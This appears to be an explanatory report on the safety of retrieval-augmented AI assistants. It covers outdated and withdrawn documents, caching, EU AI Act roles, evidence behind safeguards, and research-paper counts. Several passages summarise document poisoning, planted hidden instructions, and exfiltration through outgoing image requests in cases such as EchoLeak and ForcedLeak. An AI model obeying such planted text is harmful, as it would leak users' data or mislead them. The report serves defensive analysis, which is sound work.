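Suppose a shop's refund policy allows returns within 60 days. At 9:00 on Monday, an employee deletes the file and publishes a new policy with a 30-day limit. The shop's assistant updates its index every night at 2:00. To save time and money, it also caches answers to common questions for 12 hours.

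On Monday afternoon, a customer asks whether they can return shoes after 45 days. The index still holds the old policy but not yet the new one, so the assistant says yes and cites a file that no longer exists. The other safeguards do not catch the error. The permission check lets the passage through because any customer may read it, a poison filter is not designed to remove genuine documents, and the answer passes a grounding check because the passage supports it.

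The outcome at 2:00 on Tuesday depends on how the update works. A simple program goes through the files in the folder and adds or replaces their passages. The old policy's file is no longer there, so its passages stay in the index indefinitely, and the retriever can return either policy or both. A better program also compares the index with the folder and deletes any passage whose file is gone.

The cache adds a further delay even if the update works properly. The assistant might write an answer at 1:59 on Tuesday, just before the update, and repeat it from the cache until 13:59:

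longest delay = time to the next update + cache lifetime = 17 + 12 = 29 hours

If ten customers an hour ask about refunds, up to 290 could get the wrong limit. Clearing the cache whenever the index changes would reduce the delay to 17 hours and the number to 170. The assistant could instead check that each source file still exists before using a passage. It would then stop using the old policy almost immediately, but every answer would be slower, and the assistant would fail whenever the file store was unavailable.

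The same problem affects poisoned documents. In an earlier article in the same series, Eric found that a model kept reading a poisoned document after it was withdrawn, until someone rebuilt the corpus. Deleting a malicious file is therefore not enough to end the attack.

DSK states that deletion must cover both the original documents and the vector database, which holds the passages and their embeddings. Deleting only the text would not be enough, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct it from the embeddings. DSK considers deletion from the database straightforward because the operator can locate each entry, whereas deleting a fact from a language model remains largely unsolved. DSK does not mention caches, which may still hold deleted text. Restoring an old backup could also bring deleted text back.

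### Who is responsible for what

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between models and systems. According to DSK's glossary, the language model in a RAG system is usually a "general-purpose AI model", and the finished product, with its retriever and database, is an "AI system".

The law also defines "deployer" more narrowly than engineers often do. A company that develops a system and offers it under its own name is the provider, while an organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer. With Copilot, OpenAI or Anthropic provides the model, Microsoft provides the system, and the customer deploys it. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

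Model providers must document their models and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about leave would probably not qualify, but one that ranks job applicants would. A legal research tool can qualify if a court uses it to research and interpret the law, although the same tool in a law firm generally would not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and test the systems, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs. The National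 Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

This division leaves a gap for ordinary workplace assistants. Outside the high-risk uses, the Act does not generally require anyone to test the model together with the customer's files. The model's maker can test the model but has never seen those files, and the customer, who knows them, cannot retrain the model.

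Privacy law places more of the burden on the organisation that runs the system. That organisation needs a legal basis for turning personal data into embeddings, and it must be able to correct or delete the data on request. It can also inherit legal problems from the model's maker. DSK stresses that adding retrieval does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful, though retrieval may count as one of several measures that reduce the risk to the people whose data is involved.

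Another EU reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that the duty does not target excessive agency, a risk that OWASP had just moved up its list. The duty covers severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, but an assistant with too many permissions can cause harm while its software works as designed.

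### How much evidence supports the advice

Much of the advice adapts established security practice. Ammann and colleagues, for example, built their framework by combining considerations specific to RAG with existing standards and general guidelines. This is sensible, since access control and logging have long been useful in other software, but their usefulness there does not show how well they work in systems that include a language model.

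| Safeguard | Closest published evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Approving sources | Extra correct passages made most poisoning attacks much less successful | Measured, but only indirectly |
| Recording provenance | ForcedLeak used text whose outside origin was no longer apparent | One vulnerability report |
| Checking permissions before the search | A model cannot copy a passage that it never receives | Strong in principle, with few tests |
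| Separating untrusted text | RobustRAG limits each passage's influence on the answer | A proof for answers, but not for actions |
| Instructing the model | Warnings made some models safer and others less safe | Measured, with mixed results |
| Limiting links and actions | Several attacks on products needed an outgoing image request | Vulnerability reports and vendors' fixes |
| Checking outputs | Retrieved documents changed the verdicts of safety filters | Measured, with mixed results |
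| Logging | No direct test | General security practice |
| Removing withdrawn documents | A withdrawn document still reached the model in a developer's test | One small demonstration |

Guidance should not necessarily put the most measured safeguards first. Researchers can easily test a filter on a public dataset, but they would need access to a company's files and staff to measure how well the company approves sources or deletes old policies. Permission checks and limits on outgoing links have less statistical evidence, but deployers have good reason to prefer them because they do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

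The largest omission is harmful answers that a model writes after reading harmless documents. In An and colleagues' tests, these made up most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. DSK does not discuss them, and OWASP does not name them in any of its ten headings. ANSSI organises its guide around confidentiality, integrity and availability, but such an answer need not violate any of these, because it can occur without a leaked secret, an altered document or an interruption in service.

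Most of the recommended safeguards would not help either, because the sources are genuine, the user is allowed to read them, and the model can write a dangerous reply without an outgoing link. An output check might catch the reply, but the operator would first have to know the problem exists. The practical remedy is to test the finished product with harmful questions, using its own documents and instructions, before release and after any substantial change to the model or the corpus.

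## Counts of research papers, and why standalone models get most attention

Few researchers have tested finished products in this way, and An and colleagues observed in 2025 that most safety studies leave out retrieved documents. Published counts of papers support a broader version of that claim, since they show far more work on models than on the products built from them. But the main counts do not measure RAG research itself, which is extensive but mostly concerns attackers. Very little of that research deals with harmful answers that a model writes after reading ordinary documents.

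### What the counts measured

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, the team identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. The companies' work concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release.

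To measure research on deployment, the team ran a separate keyword search for eight high-stakes topics: medicine, finance, misinformation, accuracy, commerce, copyright, disclosure, and effects on users' behaviour. These topics appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

It is easy to mistake these percentages for shares of safety research. They are shares of all the generative AI papers, including the many that have nothing to do with safety. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the team had:

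companies: 67 / 1,527 ≈ 4.4%

universities: 217 / 3,578 ≈ 6.1%

The figure is higher as a share of safety research. The team had classified about 40% of the papers on these topics, or roughly 114, as safety papers. These make up 17% of the some 670 safety papers overall. Deployment still gets much less attention than training and testing, but the gap is smaller than in the headline figures.

The search could also miss papers that didn't use its keywords. For medicine, these included "hospital" and "clinician", so a paper on medical advice that used neither word could be missing. Neither legal research nor retrieval had its own keywords. Strauss and colleagues mention RAG once, as one of the components that affect a product's safety, but they did not count papers about it. A paper on poisoned documents would have counted only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "misinformation".

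Much of the relevant work also falls outside the sample. RAG-Safety-Bench, for example, comes from the University of Ottawa. The count ends in March 2025, before EchoLeak became public and before most of the experiments with harmful questions.

Two later counts cover more recent papers. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) searched the titles of 28,560 papers from three machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. They estimate that there are 8 to 12 times as many papers on training safer models as on controls around a model in use, such as permission checks and output filters. The estimate is rough because titles give little information about papers and some of the lists they searched were incomplete. Ng, Han and colleagues also argue for more work on such controls, so they had an interest in finding a gap.

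In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to learn how the field treats racial harm. Silva used language models to identify 2,182 safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and more than half of these were from 2025. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores. Only 0.8%, or about 17 papers, used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4%, or about nine, audited a deployed system. Among papers on AI ethics, both figures were close to 5%.

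Part of that difference comes from Silva's definition of safety, which covers misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems, but leaves most work on discrimination and privacy to ethics. An audit of a product for social bias would normally count as ethics. The ten conferences also exclude those devoted to computer security, such as the one where Shafran and colleagues presented their blocker documents. The sorting is somewhat uncertain too. When a second language model classified papers by whether safety or ethics was central, it agreed with the first 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46.

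Narrower categories can make the gap look smaller. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists 60 papers on real-world deployment and testing and 50 on monitoring after release, compared with 66 on analysing the circuits inside models. But its wider group of deployment topics includes robotics, so these numbers are weak evidence about research on language-model products.

### A large literature, mostly about attackers

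The best picture of RAG research comes from Xu and colleagues, who searched five scholarly sources for work on RAG security published between May 2020 and April 2026. The search returned 17,256 records, and removing duplicates and entries without abstracts left 8,262. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, which left 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these and added three they found by following references.

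Of the final 135 works, 64 mainly present attacks, 56 present defences, and 15 evaluate systems. The survey sorts the attacks and defences by the stage at which they first act.

| Stage | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 42 | 4 |
| Search and ranking | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the context | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private text | 16 | 19 |

Counting each paper at its first stage explains some of the imbalance. A planted document with hidden instructions counts as an attack on the corpus, even though the instructions take effect only when the model reads them. This is why the third row has just one attack. The experts also left out about three-quarters of the eligible works, so the proportions partly reflect their choices.

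Only four defences begin with the corpus, and neither point explains why. Official guidance recommends vetting sources, but researchers have mostly worked on catching bad text after it enters the collection, probably because filters are easier to test.

The survey hardly covers harmful answers based on ordinary documents. Of its 15 evaluations, it describes only An and colleagues' study as a comparison of safety with and without retrieval. This is partly because Xu and colleagues excluded general model safety and ordinary answer quality unless retrieval created the risk or made it materially worse. The 15 also don't include the studies by Yu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, although both appeared during the survey period. We therefore cannot tell from the survey how rare such research is.

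Indira Saravanan and Fraser searched the same field for work on safety without an attacker. They name four earlier studies, three of them on agents or search, and conclude that most research on RAG safety and security concerns attacks on the document collection. Even if they missed several papers, such studies are far fewer than the 42 attacks on the collection. An and colleagues' complaint is therefore too broad, since researchers have studied RAG a great deal, though usually with an attacker in the experiment.

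### Why researchers leave retrieval out

At least six obstacles could plausibly explain why safety tests so often use a model alone. The obstacles are mostly well documented, but it is harder to show that they prevented research, because there is no record of the studies that nobody ran.

| Proposed cause | Is there evidence of the obstacle? | Is there evidence that it limited research on retrieval? |
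|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks need fixed inputs | Yes | It shaped the design of one benchmark |
| Every deployer's corpus differs | Yes | The choice of corpus limited the harms that one benchmark covers |
| Usage data are private | Yes | Inferred |
| Terms of service restrict harmful questions | Yes | One team gives this as its reason for leaving out commercial models |
| Makers have commercial incentives | Some | Inferred, and the counts support it only in part |
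| Responsibility is divided | Yes | Inferred |

A benchmark is normally a fixed list of questions that anyone can put to any model. With retrieval, the same question can produce a different input for every corpus, search method and number of passages. Suppose a team wants to compare ten models. Testing them alone takes ten runs of the benchmark. With three corpora, two retrievers and three values of k, it takes:

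10 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 180 runs

Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided this by giving the models a fixed set of documents, which makes results comparable but leaves the retriever untested. Their benchmark shows that researchers can keep inputs fixed and still include retrieved text. The need for fixed inputs is therefore a better explanation for the lack of tests on complete products than for the lack of any tests with documents.

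Differences between corpora are a harder problem. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Wikipedia, so they left out privacy, assuming that a public encyclopedia contains no private information. They also left out copyright, because Wikipedia forbids users to upload protected material without permission. Both risks could matter a great deal in a company's files. Using Wikipedia also determined the balance of subjects. Of the 987 questions in the full benchmark, 304 concern explosives and only seven concern radiological weapons. A hospital's or bank's documents would cover a very different mix of subjects, which outsiders could not measure without access to them.

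Outsiders also lack records of how people use these products. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the conversation logs, safety incident reports and internal test results, while independent researchers rely on incident databases, old or heavily summarised chat data, and public testing. Even the companies' own publications can miss business use. Strauss and colleagues report that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered only people using the company's app, not business customers who reach its models through the programming interface, as a firm building its own RAG product might. The lack of data probably discourages studies of everyday failures, but it cannot explain why researchers so rarely add a public corpus to a standard safety test.

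Terms of service are the most clearly documented cause, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser give them as their reason for testing only open models. They do not prevent all testing of closed models, since An and colleagues put thousands of harmful questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some teams are evidently more cautious than others, or read the terms differently. Strauss and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who study deployed systems, which could reduce uncertainty about what testing is allowed.

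Strauss and colleagues put more weight on commercial incentives. A company has little reason to publish research that could hurt sales or help someone sue it. They also note that published research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company was holding papers back from competitors.

Their figures only partly support this explanation. Universities don't sell assistants, yet only 6% of their papers covered the eight deployment topics. Company papers were less likely than university papers to cover medicine (0.6% versus 1.5%) but twice as likely to cover accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors (1.6% versus 0.8%). Accuracy is also the topic closest to what RAG vendors promise. Commercial incentives may therefore affect which risks companies study more than whether they study deployment at all.

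Strauss and colleagues also say a long-standing concern with human extinction leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. That concern may explain how the field began, but it is not the subject of most papers. In Silva's count, interpretability (the study of how models work inside), adversarial testing and alignment training made up 72% of safety papers. Deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and methods for controlling an uncooperative model together made up 1.3%.

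The last explanation is that nobody is clearly responsible for the combination of model and documents. When a company builds on a model through the programming interface, it takes on much of the responsibility for safety. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well such companies install safeguards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the model's maker may also update the model outside the product owner's control. A deployer could test its assistant thoroughly in March and be running a different model in April. This weakens the incentive to pay for a thorough test, although no study has measured by how much.

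### The case for testing models first

One model can serve thousands of products, so a fault in it can reach all of them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares this to what reliability engineers call a common-mode failure, in which every backup has the same defect. Singhal criticises model-centred safety, but the comparison also supports testing models early. If a developer corrects a weakness before release, every deployer benefits, including small companies that could never have found it themselves.

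There is also a practical argument, since usually only the model's maker can apply some remedies, such as the safety training with retrieval that worked for Zhan and colleagues.

Standalone results also have some predictive value, since the models that were safest without documents were mostly also the safest with them. For An and colleagues' eleven models, the rank correlation between unsafe response rates with and without documents is about 0.79, where 1 means that the two tests order the models identically and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Among the eight models that gave less than 4% unsafe answers on their own, the correlation is only about 0.44. A standalone test is therefore an easy way to reject the worst models but a poor way to choose among the better ones.

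It also cannot test parts the model does not control. Xu and colleagues point out that better training may stop a model from obeying a malicious passage but does not keep the passage out of the corpus. Better training also does not correct an access list or delete an outdated policy.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers who work on aircraft and other complex machines have long argued that testing parts separately is not enough. According to *When Openness Fails* (2025), their discipline, system safety, treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system. This means that safety depends on how the parts interact, so an accident can happen even if every part works as intended.

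The outdated leave policy is an example of this in a RAG product. The retriever, the permission filter and the model can all work correctly while the employee still gets a wrong answer, so testing the model more thoroughly would not reveal the fault.

Singhal explains the disagreement using two definitions. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, judged by society's current values and taking foreseeable misuse into account. In computing, security usually means enforcing a policy written by the system's owner. Singhal argues that, by these definitions, AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly provide security, because each company sets the limits and then checks whether its own model stays within them. Singhal accepts that such checks can reduce real risks but denies that they show a deployed system is safe. The argument is conceptual and includes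 no measurements, but Singhal identifies a real gap between a claim about a model and a claim about a product.

The user is also part of the system. Kempermann and colleagues had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first without information about the user and then with it. For highly vulnerable users, the score for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding realistic personal details to the questions did not close the gap. People with relevant professional experience wrote the user profiles, but the team did not formally check the ratings against human judgements, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, even a test of the complete software would miss some harm unless the testers also considered who would act on the answer.

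Some supporters of system safety go further. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, objects that the available remedies mostly address the model or neighbouring technical parts. It suggests that a simpler system may be a more logical choice than general-purpose AI for many safety-critical uses. This could be good advice for a tool that calculates drug doses, but it is much harder to apply to a workplace assistant, which people buy largely because it can answer almost any question.

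One problem with whole-system testing is deciding where the system ends. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model pursues a goal from weaknesses in the surrounding software, permissions and oversight, but notes that a model with its safeguards can become one component of a larger system. A RAG assistant might be the whole system to the company that sells it but only a small part of the system to the hospital that uses it. Without an agreed boundary, the seller could test the assistant on sample documents and the hospital could assume that this was enough, so nobody would test it with patients' records.

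More than 100 participants from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society groups, discussed model and system testing at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The consensus report that followed in July keeps model evaluation as a main part of risk assessment and also treats system safety as a separate topic, covering users, tools and how an organisation responds when it finds a problem. It recommends that evaluators record the system's version, its environment and the testing method, because the same model may behave differently in another setup. For agents, it adds that the prompts, tools and environment must be safe as well as the model.

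The document records what its expert participants agreed researchers should work on, not which tests work best. None of its headings concerns retrieval, and it excludes AI policy. It acknowledges that audits of systems and organisations are still uncommon. It also spreads responsibility for agents among model developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and says that none of them can ensure alone that agents are reliable and secure. This is realistic, but it does not settle who should pay for testing a particular assistant with a particular company's files.
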